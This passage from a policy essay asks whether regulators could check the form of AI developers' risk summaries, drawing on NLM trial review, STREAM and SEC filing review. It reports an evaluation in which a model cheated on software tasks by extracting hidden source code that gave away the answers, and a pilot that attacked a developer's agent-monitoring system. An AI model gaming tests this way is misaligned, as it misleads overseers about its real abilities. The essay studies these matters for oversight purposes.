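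In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services will have similar duties. Under the Act's final text, the department charges each large frontier developer a share of the running costs. Government Technology, a trade publication, reported that the office "will assess large frontier developers", but in the Act "assess" refers to this charge, not to a review.

New York's office will have one real power to get a document corrected. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a developer that fails to correct false information in its disclosure statement. But that statement only covers details such as the developer's addresses, owners and contacts, so a wrong test score in a risk summary carries no daily fine. The office might be able to use its rulemaking power to set a standard format for the summaries or to start checking them,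 depending on how broad that power is.

The EU's AI Office is in the position most like NLM's, because each developer that signed the code sends it a report before putting a model on sale. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code is partly meant to help the office assess whether those developers comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

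The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognizes that developers will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art. To assess whether a developer has complied, an official must judge the methods themselves, which NLM's reviewers never do for a trial.

None of these laws assigns an official to review risk reports the way NLM reviews trial results. Neither state has a rule like NLM's older one, which held back a faulty record until it was corrected, or a procedure like its 2020 one, which posts the record with the faults shown. The EU's code gives officials the report but does not set up a public list of the report's faults.

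### Three checks that are not form review

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 questions about why laboratory experiments fail. The model answers 72 correctly, but someone types 52 into the summary. The summary also reports that human experts averaged 60 on the same questions and concludes that the model is less capable than an expert.

A form reviewer would pass this summary because it gives the number of questions, both scores and a conclusion that follows from them. The reviewer could have objected if the developer had left out the experts' score, or written 52 in one place and 72 in another.

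A ban on false statements is different because it makes the developer responsible for accuracy but doesn't assign anyone to look for mistakes. The California and New York laws both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

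The ban also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, which may well cover a typing mistake. The rule for trial sponsors is stricter because it forbids information that is false or misleading "in any particular".

An outside audit, as in Illinois's SB 315, could find the mistake if the auditor saw the developer's test logs. NLM's reviewers have no comparable records. Auditors could also check whether the developer had followed its framework, if the framework was specific enough. California and New York only require developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so a developer could truthfully report that it used none.

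A regulator running its own evaluation would test the model directly instead of relying on the developer's records. It might get 80 correct answers by giving the model better instructions, and would then know that even the true score of 72 was too low. A regulator with access to the model, the questions and enough skilled staff could repeat a benchmark much more easily than a medical trial, which requires recruiting new patients and waiting for results.

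### A checklist for biological and chemical tests

California and New York don't define a complete account of a test, but researchers have tried to do so for chemical and biological risks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", proposes a standard for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. Its eight authors include researchers from METR and SecureBio, which work on testing AI models, GovAI, which studies AI policy, and Stanford University. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

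STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which ability the test measures, and what kind of attacker might use it |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, and who wrote the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | What the testers did to get the model's best performance |
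| Model performance | 3 | The average score, with a margin of error |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. For example, a multiple-choice test needs no human graders, and a report that includes scores from human experts doesn't have to explain why they are missing.

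A report gets 1 point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The half point requires everything on a list of minimum contents, and the full point also requires all or most of a longer list. The developer in the example meets the minimum for that criterion if it states that its model answered 100 questions. It gets the full point if those questions were the whole test. If they came from a longer test, the full point also requires the original number of questions and an explanation of how the developer chose the 100. Graders score the first five categories separately for each test, while the category on interpretation can apply to the whole report.

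Under STREAM, the report itself must contain all the required information, even if it has been published elsewhere. A developer can leave out details that might help an attacker if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts in the report.

McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for clinical trials, as a model for STREAM. STREAM does not yet cover "uplift studies", which resemble clinical trials even more closely. In an uplift study, people attempt a difficult task with or without help from an AI system, often in a randomized trial. For now, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that evaluators running these studies borrow from existing medical guidelines.

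### Results for three model reports

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They combined the alternative criteria, which seems to be why they used 23 criteria instead of 28. Of the 23, 8 were each fully met by at least one report for at least one test, 8 were met only in part, and 7 were not met by any report.

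Those figures combine the best parts of all three reports, and the accounts of individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI's account of a test on laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and its account of long-form questions about biological risk met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

The gaps limited what readers could conclude. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test, which makes that comparison too favorable to the model. Without a human comparison, a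 score is hard to interpret, much like the average of 6.2 on an unnamed well-being scale.

The o3 report had a different problem, in that its virology test probably missed an improvement over o1, the previous model. OpenAI tested both models on troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version of the test with one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which helped develop the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which version it had used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so this was hardly concealment. But a reader of the original report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

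None of the three reports gave an example question from any of its tests. Without one, readers couldn't tell, for example, whether Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on biological weapons required the model to recall facts or plan something difficult. Developers may worry about helping attackers, but they could remove the name of a pathogen and still show how hard the question is. The reports also did not fully describe how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, and they did not state what results would have led to a different conclusion.

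These are only three reports, all published before STREAM existed, and they came from companies that were already among the most open. Reed and colleagues expect that reporting has improved over time, so the scores may not describe the system cards of late 2026. All three had also helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard. (Their paper refers to the criterion on example questions by three different numbers, which an NLM reviewer would probably have sent back.)

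### What STREAM leaves to experts

STREAM's designers wanted different graders to reach mostly the same scores, so they had five people grade two model reports with a draft and then clarified its wording. Even so, Reed and colleagues found that some subjective judgment was unavoidable. For most of the tests, two of the three graded the report separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, voting in a few cases. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

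Some criteria are easy to apply, such as whether a report gives the number of questions. Others require a developer to describe its methods in "sufficient detail", and a grader who has never tested a model may not know what is missing. NLM had a similar but milder problem with its own criteria.

McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report could meet the STREAM standard even if its tests and risk assessment were badly flawed, and they warn against using the score to decide whether a model is safe. STREAM asks a developer to explain why the 100 questions in its test are a suitable measure of a dangerous ability, but it takes a biologist to tell whether the explanation is right.

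Graders also can't see everything a developer has left out. Suppose the laboratory test originally had 120 questions and the developer dropped the 20 on which its model looked most dangerous. STREAM requires the developer to disclose this, but if the developer's report mentions only 100 questions, a grader who doesn't know the original test will give the report the full point.

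## Could a regulator check an AI summary's form and leave its conclusions alone?

A regulator that wanted to copy NLM's review would first have to decide which questions its staff could ask. Possible checks on an AI risk summary differ in how much the reviewer has to know and in whether answering them means judging the model's safety. STREAM already includes most of the clerical and expert checks in this table. The grouping is an inference from NLM's limits, not a published proposal.

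| Kind of check | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Clerical | Does the summary name the exact version of the model? Does it give the number of questions and attempts? Do the text and tables agree? |
| Expert, without a verdict | Does the summary define its scales and state its scoring rules? Does it describe the people in any human comparison and the conditions they worked under? |
| Verdict on the conclusion | Were the tests hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability? Do the results support the stated level of risk? Is that risk acceptable? |

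Form review would cover the clerical and expert checks and stop before the verdict.

A single experiment can raise all three kinds of question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, concludes that the model is less able than Claude Mythos 5 to help develop new biological weapons. The two models did about equally well on the automated tests, so Anthropic relied on other evidence, including a small trial. In the trial, each model planned a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 had two attempts and produced 17 designs in one and none in the other.

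A clerk could confirm that the card gives the number of attempts and discloses that Opus 5 was an early version. An expert might notice that the card doesn't make clear which effort setting Mythos 5 used, and ask for it. Neither would have to decide whether three runs are enough to rank two models on such a serious risk. (Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't run these experiments at scale.)

Reviewers who judge a summary's conclusions need far more access than those who check only its form. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices, with roughly an employee's access to its systems, staff and documents. In a pilot in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The pilot found several previously unknown vulnerabilities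 that even a careful reading of a system card would not have revealed.

### Mistakes that Anthropic corrected itself

Anthropic lists later corrections at the front of its system cards, which gives some idea of what a form reviewer might catch.

The most important one is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on June 9. It concerns alignment risk, the risk of serious harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions. This risk was "low" in the summary at the front but "very low" in section 2.4. Anthropic changed the summary to "very low" on June 25. A reviewer who compared the two passages should have caught the mismatch on the first day, but would not have known which version was right.

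Other mistakes would probably have passed review. The same card described a change in how Anthropic graded one benchmark, but the published scores came from runs without that change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gave a limit of one million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) for a test that had no limit. Both statements were plausible, and a reviewer without the test logs would have had no reason to question them.

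Two corrections to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 fall between form and conclusions. One changed a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%, an error a reviewer could have caught only if the right figure appeared elsewhere in the card. The other fixed an earlier promise that Anthropic had misquoted as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, when it covered only "all future frontier models". Anyone who looked up the original would have seen the missing word, but that word also determines which models the promise applies to.

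These are only the mistakes that Anthropic found and listed, so they can't tell us how many remain.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts.

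| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much partly because few tasks are long enough to show which is right. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. When METR excluded attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

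Each rule can be defended. One reason to count a stolen answer as a failure is that the model hasn't shown it can do the work. But the model might have managed the work honestly if it had tried, so counting failures may understate its ability. Someone worried about an AI system breaking out of its restrictions may regard a clever exploit as a worrying success. A form reviewer doesn't have to choose among these arguments.

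METR published all three results with their rules, so it would pass this check. But a developer might quote only the lowest figure in its own risk summary. The reviewer could then write:

> Major issue: The summary reports a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours but does not state how the evaluator scored attempts in which the model cheated. Please state the rule and the margin of error beside the figure. Please also include any results the evaluator published under other scoring rules.

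METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. A reviewer who checks only form could ask the developer to name that evidence, but could not rule on whether it makes up for the unreliable time horizon.

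The reviewer could also ask about the terms of the test, since California requires developers to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reports that the staff's review did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A summary that mentioned only "independent testing by METR" would omit the confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's approval of the post, which readers need to know about.

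### When "very low" became "low"

The July card for Opus 5 rated alignment risk "very low". On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated it "low rather than very low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, so this "low" reflected a change of judgment, unlike the one in June, which was an editing mistake.

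It is hard to tell how large that change was. The July card's section on alignment risk does not define "very low", and Anthropic has attached various qualifications to the phrase:

- Anthropic (2025) called the risk from Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible" in a pilot risk report.
- For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shortened this to "very low but not negligible".
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".
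- The body of the July card has "very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview", and the summary at the front leaves out everything after "very low".

If the risk can rise and still be "very low", readers need to know how wide that level is. The kind of harm may also have changed. The July card's rating covers "significantly harmful outcomes", while the September summary refers to "catastrophic harm". Anthropic may mean the same thing by both, but a reader can't be sure. A reviewer could write:

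> Major issue: The summary changes the alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" but does not define these terms. Please list the levels on the scale and explain what separates them, or state that the ratings are overall judgments without fixed boundaries. Please also state which harms the rating covers.

Anthropic could reply that nobody can put a meaningful number on this risk. That would be reasonable, and the reviewer should accept it if the summary explains it to readers. But if the reviewer asked why the incidents had raised the rating by one level and not two, the question would be about Anthropic's judgment.

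### Separating the data from the conclusion

An NLM reviewer can strike out "The tablet improves well-being" and the record is still useful, because the tables remain. An AI risk summary exists to state a conclusion, so striking out "alignment risk is low" would remove the sentence most readers want.

A regulator could instead ask developers to split the summary into a data section and a conclusion section. This is an inference from NLM's practice, not a published proposal. The data section would have a row for each test, listing the model version, the number of questions and attempts, the scoring rule, the score and any human comparison. Staff would review this section. In the conclusion section, the developer would describe the risk in its own words, under a notice that nobody had reviewed its judgment.

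The data and conclusions sections would have to be linked, or a developer could move its weakest numbers into the conclusions, which nobody would review. Every figure in the conclusions would have to appear in the data section, and each conclusion would have to list the evidence behind it. A reviewer could enforce both rules without deciding whether the evidence was good enough.

The split would work well for benchmark scores but less well for other evidence. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 can't replace its researchers mainly because its staff used the model extensively and it didn't seem close. That impression doesn't fit easily in a table, but it may be better evidence than the scores. Opus 5 beat the human thresholds on all but two of Anthropic's automated research tasks, and Anthropic no longer relies on those tasks to rule out danger. It also keeps some of its measures of AI's effect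 on its research private for competitive reasons. A regulator could therefore find no errors in the reviewed section while most of the argument for safety was in the unreviewed one.

A developer could at least label such evidence as staff experience or unpublished data. Readers would then know how much of the argument the review had covered.

### The claim inventory

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI safety papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Authors would list every claim that an advanced model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected against misuse. For each claim, they would state its scope, the materials needed to evaluate it, who can see those materials, and what remains uncertain.

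The scope statement identifies the model version, the test environment, the surrounding software and the known sources of error. The first year's review would be quite close to form review, because reviewers would check only that the inventory and scope statements were present and coherent, and would pass specialist questions to experts.

Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote their proposal for a conference and note that it isn't ready-made regulatory infrastructure. Adapting it for a regulator is therefore an inference. An entry based on METR's evaluation might look like this:

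| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development |
| Model version | The final version or the one without safeguards, stated for each result |
| Evidence | Time horizon under three scoring rules; other benchmark scores from OpenAI; the long-term trend |
| Who can see it | The public for the time horizon; the developer would have to specify for the rest |
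| Uncertainty | The time horizon depends on the treatment of cheating, and several long tasks have no usable data |

This entry lets a reader see that the claim does not depend on the time horizon alone. A well-completed entry can still support a weak claim. In the proposal's invented example, a developer claims its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts. According to the scope statement, the testers gave the model each prompt without examples or extra tools. A form reviewer would accept this disclosure, but an expert might think the test was far too easy to pass.

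(The same example contains a claim that training "reduces" the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests from 71% to 94%. A consistency check would have caught that one.)

Part of the proposal restricts conclusions as well as form. If not even a confidential panel can see the evidence for a claim, authors may mention the claim as background but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. A conference can set that condition for papers it publishes, but a regulator that did the same would be deciding which conclusions a developer may draw.

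### How the SEC reviews company filings

A second precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) review of company filings, which contain many conclusions. In an annual report, managers explain why profits fell and say whether they expect to have enough cash for the coming year. SEC staff send the company written comments on such filings. They may ask for the basis of a claim to be the "market leader", for example, without ruling on whether the claim is true.

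The SEC's stated limits resemble NLM's. Its staff do not judge whether an investment is good or suits a particular investor, and the company remains responsible for the accuracy of its filing. When a company offers securities to the public, its prospectus must state that the SEC has not approved them or judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. The Securities Act of 1933 makes it illegal to tell a buyer otherwise.

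SEC staff don't fully review every filing. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, they have had to review each listed company at least once every three years. They publish their comments and the company's answers no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends, so investors may trade on an annual report for some time without knowing what the staff questioned. Under its 2020 procedure, by contrast, NLM posts major comments beside the trial results while the review is still open.

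The SEC's experience shows that officials can comment on a document that contains conclusions without endorsing them. But SEC reviewers can apply detailed accounting standards, and an independent auditor has already checked the annual accounts against the company's books. An AI regulator would lack both advantages, because AI developers have no comparable standards for measuring risk, and California and New York do not require an audit of the test results behind a summary.

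### Would readers mistake review for approval?

A developer could advertise that a regulator had reviewed its summary, and many people would take this to mean the model was safe. The review might also make a bad assessment more persuasive, because a clear and consistent document looks trustworthy.

A regulator could copy the SEC by requiring a prominent disclaimer and banning claims of official approval. Disclaimers help only people who read them, so it might be better not to give developers anything to advertise, such as a badge or a score. The regulator would publish its unresolved comments and remove them once the developer had addressed them, as NLM does. Vishwarupe and colleagues prefer visible labels, such as "Confidentially Reviewed", on accepted papers. Those labels might suit researchers who know what they mean, but a customer choosing an AI product could easily misread them.

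Even with these precautions, some readers would probably trust a summary too much. A regulator would have to weigh that against the faults it expected the review to remove.

### Tests without agreed units

AI test results may seem impossible to review because the field hasn't agreed on what to measure. Developers invent many of their own tests and replace them within months, whereas blood pressure has a standard unit.

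NLM's reviewers don't need such agreement. They accept a measure that no other trial uses as long as a reader can tell what the numbers mean. Anthropic's description of one biology test shows that AI developers can meet a similar standard. The card for Opus 5 compares the model with 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. It also states that they were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task, and lists the time and computing resources the model had.

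The lack of required outcomes is more serious. Unlike a trial sponsor, an AI developer can drop a test that gives an embarrassing result and leave no trace. As a partial remedy, a reviewer could compare each summary with the previous one and ask about missing tests. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic already answers such a question by explaining that it dropped a cybersecurity test called CyberGym after the best models had reached or nearly reached the maximum score.

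That comparison wouldn't catch a new test that the developer ran once and never mentioned. To catch it, the regulator would have to require developers to file a list of planned tests before running them, the way trial sponsors register outcomes. This is an inference from trial registration, and the requirement would have drawbacks. Testers often learn what to measure by experimenting with the model, so they would need to be allowed to add tests later and explain why.

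### Details too dangerous to publish

Some information that would make a test understandable could also help an attacker. For instance, a summary might have to leave out the questions about a particular pathogen, and a reviewer who saw only the public version could not check them.

STREAM proposes confirmation by an independent body, and Anthropic did something similar for its 2025 pilot risk report. It gave the redacted text to METR and an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to keep editorial control of their reports and to say whether any redaction is material to their conclusions.

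A form reviewer could then check that the summary marks each redaction, gives a reason for it and names the outside body that saw the redacted text. California's law already requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as they safely can. These checks wouldn't show whether the redacted evidence was any good. They would also do little if the outside body depended on the developer for money or access, so the summary should disclose those ties.

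### Pressure on what developers write

In the United States, comments from a regulator could also raise a free-speech problem. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* in 1985, the Supreme Court has been fairly tolerant of rules requiring businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. Courts are more skeptical of rules that make companies express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

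On that reasoning, a regulator could probably ask how many questions a test contained. Requiring a definition of "low" risk would be somewhat harder to defend, and ordering a change from "low" to "moderate" would be very hard to defend. Courts have not settled how to treat the AI summaries themselves.

Officials can also apply pressure without giving an order. A government that wanted its AI industry to look safe could query every alarming finding and ignore the reassuring ones, and a government hostile to a particular developer could do the reverse. A developer that hoped for public contracts might then change its conclusions to suit the government.

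The regulator could limit improper pressure by using standard wording for common faults, publishing every comment with the developer's reply, and barring its staff from commenting on the level of risk. These measures wouldn't prevent all of it, but they would let outsiders compare how the regulator treated different companies.

### Twelve days between releases

Anthropic published at least five system cards between May 28 and September 1, 2026. The gaps between those five were 12, 21, 24 and 39 days. If a regulator had taken 30 days for each review and Anthropic 25 days for each set of corrections, the card for Opus 4.8 would have cleared its second review cycle on August 21. By then, Anthropic had published cards for three newer releases.

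An AI regulator should be able to work much faster than NLM, because it would receive documents from only a few very large developers. Reviewers also wouldn't have to read a whole system card. In the card for Opus 5, the main section on catastrophic risks takes up 23 of more than 190 pages, and cybersecurity has a separate section. McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers' tight commercial schedules make errors more likely, which is another reason to have a second reader.

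Staff could spend more time reviewing a developer's broader reports. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report covering all its models every three to six months, in addition to the system cards. But the August 2026 report described the situation on July 15, and the blogger thezvi already considered that delay long in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Another month of review would make the information even older.

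### Hold the summary or publish it with comments?

No AI regulator uses either of NLM's procedures, so any comparison has to be an inference from clinical trials.

If a regulator withheld a faulty AI summary, as NLM withheld trial results under its older rule, but let the developer release the model, people would be using the model without any account of its risks. The regulator would also have to stop the developer from posting the summary on the developer's own website, and US courts are extremely reluctant to let officials block publication in advance. NLM has never had that problem because it withholds results only from its own site.

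The regulator could hold back the model as well as the summary until the developer corrects the summary. This would give the developer a strong incentive to make corrections quickly, which a drug company with bad results to hide lacks. But a missing definition or a wrong unit could then block a product's release, and staff who were supposed to check only the form would have considerable power over the developer's business. A state might have good reasons to require permission before a dangerous model goes on sale, but it should base that decision on how dangerous the model is, not on errors in the summary's form.

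Publishing the summary with open comments, as NLM has done with many trials since 2020, avoids these problems. Its main weakness is that most people who read about a new model probably do so in its first few days, so they would miss comments posted a month later. A regulator could reduce this problem by doing the clerical checks in the few days before release and adding expert comments afterwards. In June, a quick comparison of the summary with section 2.4 would have caught the wrong risk rating.

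The developer might then ignore the later comments, since a newer model would soon make the old summary seem irrelevant. The regulator could respond by carrying unanswered comments forward to the next summary. If Anthropic had not defined "very low" in July, the same comment would have appeared beside the September summary with its original date.
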